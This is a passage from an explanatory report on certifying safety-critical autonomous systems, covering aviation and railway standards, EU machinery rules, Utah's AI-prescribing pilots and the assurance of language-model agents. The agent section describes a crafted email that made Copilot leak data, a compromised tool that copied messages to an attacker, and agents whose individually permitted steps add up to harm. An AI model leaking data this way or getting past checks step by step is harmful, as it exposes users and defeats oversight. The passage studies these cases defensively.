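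Deciding when to let the cars back is harder. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the issues. The right correction depends on whether the cars recognised the closures. If they didn't, they need better perception. If they did and drove in anyway, their decision-making program needs to change, and only in that case would a proof about the program have helped.

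One correction has already failed to last, so the DMV has good reason to want more than another software update. By the 3/n bound, showing that the cars mishandle at most 1 closure in 1,000 takes 3,000 closures without a mistake. If a car met one closure every 20,000 freeway miles, the cars would have to drive 60 million miles on public freeways. Ten cars on a test track, each facing ten closures a day, would need a month, but the result would apply only as far as the staged closures resembled those set up by road crews and police.

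## Approval of aircraft, trains, robots and medical systems

Unlike the new rules for driverless vehicles, standards for aircraft and railways give formal proof a defined role, and a proof can sometimes replace tests. Authorities in these fields differ in what they approve, and none yet has a settled method for components that learn from data.

| Field | What the authority approves | What a formal proof can earn | Learned components |
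|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners and the riskiest drones | The aircraft type, its operator and its crew | It can replace some tests and reviews | The main standard is still a draft |
| Other drones | A particular operation | No fixed credit | No separate route yet |
| Railways and industrial plant | A system, through its safety functions | Standards strongly recommend it at the top level | Hardly covered |
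| Robots and other machines | The product, often on the manufacturer's own declaration | No fixed credit | AI requirements are due by August 2028 |
| AI prescribing in Utah | One company's product, for set tasks and a limited time | None | Physicians check its decisions, less closely over time |

### How a hazard sets the software's level

Aircraft engineers list what each system does and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly. The severity of the worst outcome determines the software's assurance level. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, lists objectives for each level.

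| Worst outcome | Level | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | B | 69 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| Major, such as minor injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set amount |
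| No effect on safety | E | 0 | No set amount |

A mid-air collision would be catastrophic, so VEC123's agent program, the Executive, would start at level A. Engineers can lower the level if a disaster requires two independent parts to fail together. They may then develop one part to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. An independent collision monitor could allow the Executive to be developed to level B, but not if both relied on the same camera. These rules come from ARP4754B, a guideline for whole aircraft systems. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds recommendations for applying it.

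An assurance level describes how rigorously the developers must work, not how often the software may fail. The usual target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies to random faults in equipment. Engineers don't calculate a failure rate for software, but accept the software once it meets its objectives. This avoids the impossibly long tests that Butler and Finelli described. The good safety record of airliners suggests that this approach works for conventional software, but doesn't show which of the 71 objectives are responsible.

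### What DO-178C requires and when proof can replace tests

Under DO-178C, developers break the system requirements down into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and finally into code. They link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code did not run, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary.

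Level A has the strictest measure of test coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the Executive enters its emergency-avoid phase if it has a report of an intruder, the aircraft is airborne and the remote pilot has not taken control. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. With ten conditions joined in this way, testers would need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

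DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis to meet many of the objectives they would otherwise meet through reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must never report that a property holds when it doesn't. Developers must also justify every assumption. If proofs replace the tests of detailed requirements, developers can't measure coverage from test runs, so they must show in some other way that the requirements are complete and that no code is unused or has unintended effects. They must always run some tests on the real flight computer. Airbus has used proofs instead of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, for some of the A380's software.

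A certifier would give VEC123's 23 checked properties less credit than their number suggests. Some of the formulas don't fully capture their requirements, the model checker AJPF would first need tool qualification, and the developers would need to argue that its results also hold on the onboard computer. Even then, the proof could replace only some tests of the Executive's decisions and no tests of the sensor.

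Proofs written by AI may fit into this system fairly easily. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. On that principle, developers would have to qualify the small program that checks the proof, but not the AI model that wrote it.

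### Why learned components don't fit

DO-178C assumes that developers can refine the software's requirements until they can write the code directly from them. EASA notes that such requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned component, which also depends on its training data. For example, nobody can write detailed requirements for recognising a grey aircraft against a grey cloud and link each one to particular parameters.

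Code coverage means little for a neural network. The code that runs the network largely repeats the same multiplications and additions with different numbers. Processing a single image may run nearly all of this code, so tests could reach full coverage without showing whether the network detects aircraft. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of gaps in existing standards, set out to explain why they "cannot be reliably used" for AI.

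SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee dates from 2019. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish in June 2026, according to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December. The group plans a separate document on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for mid-2027.

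EASA's rules are also unfinished. Its first proposal, published on 10 November 2025, sets out general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), but had not done so by September.

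The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA calls these levels 1 and 2, and reserves level 3 for "advanced automation", where people intervene little or not at all in real time. VEC123 would be at level 2 if the remote pilot oversees its decisions and probably at level 3 if not. EASA has so far covered level 3 only in draft guidance, EASA (2026), which it opened for comment in June. The draft also covers symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and facts. The Executive could well count as symbolic AI, so an agent program that developers can trace line by line under DO-178C might still have to meet requirements for AI.

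### Approving a drone's operation

Regulators can also approve what a drone does and leave the design of the aircraft largely to the operator. The EU divides drone flights into three categories. In the "open" category, the operator needs no authorisation, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms and stay within sight and below 120 metres. The "certified" category includes carrying passengers and is regulated much like crewed aviation. The "specific" category lies between these two, and an operator in it usually assesses the risk of a planned operation and asks the national authority to authorise it.

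The usual method for assessing a drone operation is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The operator scores the risk to people on the ground based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. The risk of meeting other aircraft depends on the airspace. These two risks together give a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator needs about the drone, the crew, maintenance and procedures.

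A drone three metres across that flies at low altitude, out of its pilot's sight, would typically get level III over farmland but level V over a suburb, before any credit for precautions such as a parachute. An operation in busy controlled airspace near an airport, where VEC123 might fly, gets level VI regardless of what is on the ground below.

Each level cuts how often the operator may lose control roughly tenfold, from about once in 1,000 flight hours at level III to once in a million at level VI. By the 3/n bound, 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control would support the level III rate, and a small company could manage that many. Level VI would take 3 million hours, so evidence about the design matters much more there.

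SORA also divides avoiding other aircraft into detecting, deciding, commanding and executing, with feedback to check the result. In the riskiest airspace, the whole chain must reduce the collision risk to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. In the earlier illustration, VEC123 reduced it to about a fiftieth, even when its sensor missed 1 intruder in 100 and its agent mishandled 1 in 100. VEC123 would therefore meet this target with or without a proof that removed the agent's errors, though the proof could still serve as evidence that the software is sound.

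Standards for that software are still developing. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) proposes minimum development processes for systems in the specific category. The draft doesn't prescribe detailed methods, so developers can presumably use proofs.

### Safety integrity levels in industry and on railways

Industrial regulators look at safety functions, such as shutting a valve before a tank bursts. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Fisher and colleagues note that the car standard ISO 26262 began as an adaptation of IEC 61508.

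Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once in ten years, and at most one explosion in 20,000 years is acceptable. The shut-off may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands. This requires SIL 3, which covers functions that may fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands. For functions that work continuously, the limits are on failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures of a continuous function | Formal proof under IEC 61508 | Formal proof under EN 50128 |
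|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | No recommendation | Recommended |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in a million hours | Recommended | Recommended |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

As in aviation, engineers calculate failure rates for hardware and judge software by how it was developed. EN 50128 applies this approach to railway software, and EN 50716, published in 2023, replaces that standard. Formal proof is "highly recommended" but not compulsory, though developers who leave it out must explain why and convince the assessor. They can usually choose another approved combination of techniques, so a railway can reach SIL 4 without formal proof.

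Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its engineers wrote the safety software in B, a method that turns a specification into a program through steps that each need a proof. They proved about 27,800 statements covering 86,000 lines of code and skipped unit testing. The developers reported that later tests found no errors in the proved software.

A metro also suits such a proof unusually well, because the trains run on their own track behind platform doors and equipment along the line reports where they are. It is much safer to assume that the track ahead is clear on a metro than to assume that the sensor reports every intruder in VEC123. A train that had to spot people on an open line with a camera would lose most of this advantage.

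EN 50128 and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mention AI mainly as a way to correct faults while a system is running, and advise against it at all but the lowest safety integrity levels. This advice doesn't settle whether a railway may use a neural network to detect obstacles.

### Robots under the EU's machinery and AI rules

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, which include mobile servants, robots that help people move and robots that carry them. According to Fisher and colleagues, its 2014 edition sets requirements for inherently safe design, protective measures and information for users. A manufacturer of a robot that carries people might limit the motor's power, add a sensor that stops the robot before a staircase, and warn users about steep ramps. The standard also covers hazards from wrong autonomous decisions but, unlike DO-333, has no set provision for replacing tests with proofs.

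Following the standard is one way to show that a robot meets the law. In the EU, that law will be the new Machinery Regulation, which replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027 and, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, also applies in Northern Ireland. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but some safety components that use machine learning need an outside assessor. The regulation's wording refers to "self-evolving" behaviour, and IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the treatment of such systems as the central issue. It is unclear whether a network that developers train once and then leave unchanged counts as self-evolving.

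An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 removes machinery, including robots with AI safety functions, from the direct scope of the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the machine. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as data, human oversight, record-keeping and reports of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until the machinery rules have their own.

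Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object to the amendment in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They argue that it leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years, and they describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person. The emergency brake never engages, and the forklift keeps no record of why.

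The timing is less damaging than it sounds, because the European Union used the same amendment to postpone the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. Machinery would have had to wait until then anyway, and general safety requirements for machines apply in the meantime. The objection to the content is stronger, because nobody knows yet how fully the Commission will carry over requirements such as keeping the records that the forklift lacked.

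The amendment is less strict about aviation. EU bodies must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components, but the amendment sets no deadline for those rules.

### Utah's AI prescriber

Utah is testing an approach closer to how hospitals train junior doctors, who first work under close supervision and get more independence as their supervisors gain confidence. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, under physician review in three stages, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

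Published accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's pilot, while the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages for such pilots in general.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription, for up to 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
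| 2 | The AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily, for 500 patients | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | Physicians review a weekly sample | Physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10% |

Before the system can move to the second stage, the office also requires that the AI and the physicians agree in at least 95% of cases and that the AI miss no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are rules that block a prescription or pass the patient to a person, for example when the patient is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. A critical failure returns the system to full review.

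The 95% threshold is not very informative. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, so the AI may have met the threshold before the pilot began. Agreement also measures only whether the AI prescribes as physicians would, and the AI and the physicians can make the same mistake.

The condition about hard stops is better targeted, but "hundreds of cases" can include few that test it. If 15 of 300 patients have a medical condition that should block the prescription and the AI catches all 15, it could still be missing up to 18% of such patients, with 95% confidence. The later samples can also easily miss rare mistakes. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one dangerous mistake among them, a 10% sample has only about a 10% chance of including it.

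We also learn less from supervised practice about an AI than about a doctor. A junior doctor who treats 100 acne patients well has already passed years of exams and placements and will probably notice when a rash isn't acne, but an AI with the same record may not notice. The limits on what Nolla's system can do therefore probably matter more for safety than the stages. It can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and patients can ask for a human clinician at any time.

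Those limits are also the part of the system that would suit formal proof. Engineers could check □(B pregnant ⇒ ¬A prescribe), which means the system never prescribes to a patient it believes is pregnant. As with VEC123, the proof would depend on the belief being right, and a patient may not know she is pregnant or may not say so. Utah's published conditions don't require such a proof, though outside auditors stress-test the safeguards.

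Utah has already had to tighten an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The AI could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 for each group of medicines, so a long record with one kind of drug no longer counts as evidence about another. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

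Utah's agreement with Nolla covers one product for one year, until 5 October 2027, and a licensed physician remains the prescriber of record. The Utah Office of AI Policy says that taking part is not an endorsement. The agreement relaxes only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration before the pilot started. The office replies in general terms that its pilots don't interfere with the agency's authority, which doesn't answer her question.

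## Agents built on language models

AJPF could check VEC123's Executive because programmers had written out its beliefs, goals and plans. Many newer agents have no such code. Their decisions come from a language model, a neural network that generates text. Ordinary software around the model, called an agent framework, turns some of that text into actions such as searching a database or sending an email. The actions the framework offers the model are called tools. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) points out that model checking gives strong guarantees for systems with explicit models, which these agents lack.

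### Instructions, tests and replacements

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a charity's agent that reads donor records, answers staff questions and sends emails. The charity instructs it not to disclose confidential donor information. In the Executive, such a rule could be a guard on a plan, but a language model receives it only as more text in its input. The instruction may make disclosure less likely, but neither it nor further training can rule disclosure out.

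Engineers can't check a language model's beliefs, because it has no database of them. The model may write out its reasoning, but research has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Proofs about neural networks don't help much either, because nobody can define "discloses confidential information" as a formula over words, just as nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

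The remaining option is testing. If the agent gets through 10,000 tests without a leak, the charity can report that result but can't claim that the agent is unable to leak. By the 3/n bound, the leak rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which at 1,000 requests a day means about two leaks a week. The bound applies only if real requests resemble the tests, and an attacker who finds a request that causes a leak can send it repeatedly.

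Attackers can manipulate an agent without access to its instructions. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) traces several kinds of attack to the lack of a reliable separation between instructions and data. In one case, a crafted email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak sensitive information without any action by the user.

The agent in use may also differ from the one that was tested. Some systems use a router that picks a model for each request according to cost, speed and ability, so the model can change between two steps of one task. The agent's tools change too. Lotfi and colleagues describe an email package that worked properly for fifteen releases, until one added line made it copy every outgoing message to an attacker.

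### Proofs that hold whatever the model chooses

Some properties don't depend on the model. AJPF checks a known agent program against every listed input. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, instead assume that the model could choose any available action at any moment, and prove that the framework never carries out a forbidden one.

Their proof compares two state machines, a model of the framework and an abstract machine that obeys the safety policy for every possible sequence of actions. They prove that the two start in matching states and that every step of the framework matches a permitted step of the abstract machine. By induction, the framework obeys the policy however long it runs.

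Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. The proved policy limits the agent to reading files in its own workspace, calling tools on an approved list and taking no more than a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the program verifier Dafny checked each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. This is another sign that proofs are becoming easier to produce, as Anthropic's work on software libraries showed. The proof also still holds if the model is replaced, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model.

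The proof assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the framework. A tool that can run any command on the computer would make the approved list almost meaningless. The proof also doesn't cover timing, faults in the operating system or whatever an approved tool does internally, so it wouldn't have stopped the email package from copying messages.

The specification can also be flawed. In some of Moon and Varshney's runs, the language model that wrote the specification did not fill in the field that a safety rule referred to. The rule then held trivially, and the specification passed all three automatic quality checks.

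Tzitzikas and colleagues want developers to state what kind of assurance they have for each of an agent's capabilities. For the charity's agent, the division might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent uses only approved tools | Proof about the framework |
| It sends email only to approved addresses | Proof about a rule checker in the framework |
| It looks up the right donor | Tests of the model |
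| Its emails contain nothing confidential | Tests of the model and of any filter that reads the emails |
| It resists attempts to manipulate it | Tests, including deliberate attacks |

### Permitted steps that add up to a leak

Suppose the charity's rule checker lets the agent read any donor's record and email anyone in the charity's address book. A printing company in the address book asks why a letter to a donor came back. The agent reads the donor's record and emails the company, and the rule checker permits both actions. The email contains the donor's new address, but also her bank details and a note about her illness.

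No check of a single action would catch this without examining the contents of the email. A checker that remembers earlier actions could enforce a rule about the sequence:

□(A readRecord ⇒ □¬A emailOutside)

A rule could permanently bar the agent from sending email outside the charity once it has read a record. Engineers could prove that the framework enforces this rule, because Moon and Varshney's policies can refer to the framework's state, which can include which records the agent has read. But the rule would also stop the agent from looking up a donation and then emailing the donor to say thank you.

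A finer rule would allow outside email only to a donor whose record the agent has read, and only if it has read no other donor's record. Here is how the two checkers would treat the same session:

| Action | Checking each action alone | With the finer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read Ann's record | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email Ann | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read Bob's record | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email Ann again | Allowed | Blocked, because the email could contain Bob's details |
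| Email the printing company | Allowed | Blocked |

To write to Bob, the agent would need a new session with an empty memory. If it could keep notes between sessions, Ann's details might reach Bob through them. The rule blocks many harmless emails, but it prevents this kind of leak without anyone having to judge what an email means.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that developers be required to assure whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of actions. They give two examples, neither involving an attacker. In the first, an agent manages a 5G network that reserves part of its capacity for emergency services. The agent lowers the priority of that part in small steps, each of which passes its check, until the service can't recover within the required time. As an illustration of a similar case, if each step may remove up to 5% of the remaining capacity, ten steps can remove 40%. In the second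 example, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each with good reason, but together they break a rule on how long patients must stay under observation.

The logic for such rules already exists. VEC123's rule against taxiing before clearance concerns the order of events, and a simple monitor can enforce it. According to Lotfi and colleagues, some recent tools also enforce such handwritten rules for language-model agents, though most guards still check one action at a time. They find that there is still no reliable way to derive the rules from the laws and standards that govern the agent's work. The same translation problem arose for NeuroSTAR with Virginia's driving code, and language models haven't solved it.

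Lotfi and colleagues also want assurance to cover groups of agents. If one agent reads Ann's record and passes a summary to another, which emails the printing company, neither agent's history contains both steps, so the monitor has to follow the information from one to the other. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no tests, so it is not yet known how many harmless sequences such monitors would block in a real office.

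### A certificate for business agents

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a method for certifying agents before deployment and reports test results. The method starts by defining an agent's "operational envelope": its permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, applicable regulations and level of autonomy. Software then generates test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures, and a language model judges the agent's answers.

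An agent is approved if it passes at least 95% of the scenarios and rejected if it passes less than 80%. A person decides the cases in between. A digital signature ties the resulting Trust Certificate to one version of the code, the model and the ontology. Changing any of them invalidates the certificate, so an agent can't keep it after its model is replaced, though this could mean frequent retesting.

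Tuan and Sanyal mainly tested how well their method generates scenarios. They compared four methods across five combinations of industry and country, such as American healthcare and Vietnamese banking. Each method produced three sets of 30 scenarios per combination, for 1,800 scenarios in all. They measured how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered, and how many of 25 deliberately introduced faults the scenarios exposed when run.

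| Source of the scenarios | Requirements covered | Faults exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Invented users with different characters | 33% | 53% |
| Extracts from the ontology as plain text | 45% | 57% |
| Structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology clearly beat the invented users on coverage, but its lead over the other two methods could be due to chance. It exposed the fewest faults, although the differences in fault detection were not significant. The level of coverage matters more than the ranking, because the certificate is supposed to require tests of at least 95% of the applicable rules and the best method covered about half. No agent in the study reached the 95% pass mark either.

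Another weakness of the pass mark is that it counts all failures equally, so an agent that failed 5 of 100 scenarios would be approved even if it leaked private data in all five. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the thresholds against real incidents.

There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the scenarios in the main experiment and judged them. When two other models wrote the scenarios, coverage was lower, at 30% and 40%, but Claude was still the judge. One person designed both the ontology and the checklist of legal requirements, and Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The researchers disclose all this and report the results that went against their method.

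Their best argument for testing before deployment is a case from a Vietnamese bank. In a trial, an agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names had dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. The fault was in the software around the model, so testing the model alone would probably have missed it.

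### Guaranteed safe AI

Moon and Varshney's proof covers what leaves the framework, such as an email to an approved address. It doesn't cover what happens next. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about outcomes in the world, and their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
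- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system. For example, a language model could propose a plan for a power station, and the verifier could check the plan before anyone carried it out.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The lowest level is having no world model, and the next is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, followed by models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. Engineers can write a suitable model by hand for an aircraft controller, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to generate much of the model for systems that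 deal with people or the economy.

The main objection is that a proof about the physical world inherits every error in the world model. VEC123 had the same problem on a smaller scale, because its proof did not cover intruders that the sensor missed. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critic argues that proofs about biological harm would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, adds that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors can spread into decisions and persist through later updates. A model that predicts ordinary conditions almost perfectly could still be wrong about a rare event that matters for safety.

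Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. They say that the model should include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 1 in 10,000, that comes to 99% over 100 steps, 90% over 1,000 and 37% over 10,000. The formula accounts for the model's errors, but somebody has to establish ε. By the 3/n bound, supporting this value would take 30,000 independent steps without a model error.

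Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model allow for a range of human actions and that the verifier check them all. This avoids predicting what a person will do, but a wide range can rule out useful plans. If the charity's world model allows for any recipient publishing any email, the verifier can approve only emails that contain nothing confidential.

They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need one. This is less convincing, since an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong.

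Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Dennis and colleagues defended their proofs about agents in the same way, and in both cases the assumptions still need evidence.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough, however much computing power it has. Some safe systems will therefore fail to get a proof, although the verifier need not approve any unsafe ones. Engineers would have to design systems simple enough to verify.

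### What became of the British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed these ideas with a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

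The plan has changed a good deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped funding specialised AI for writing models and proofs because he expected general models to gain many of the same abilities soon. The £18 million set aside for that work went to verification tools instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

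ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to difficulty in modelling the world, so they don't prove the critics right. But the cancelled phase would have been a good test of the critics' objection. Software is easier to verify because engineers can describe a program's surroundings much more exactly than a hospital's or a power grid's. The two sides also disagree less about software, since *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

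In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann reaches much the same conclusion as Tolmach and Klaus about specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them. The programme is also interested in monitors that check during operation whether new observations fit the world model. For VEC123, such a monitor could detect a training jet flying faster than the model allows, but perhaps too late to avoid it.
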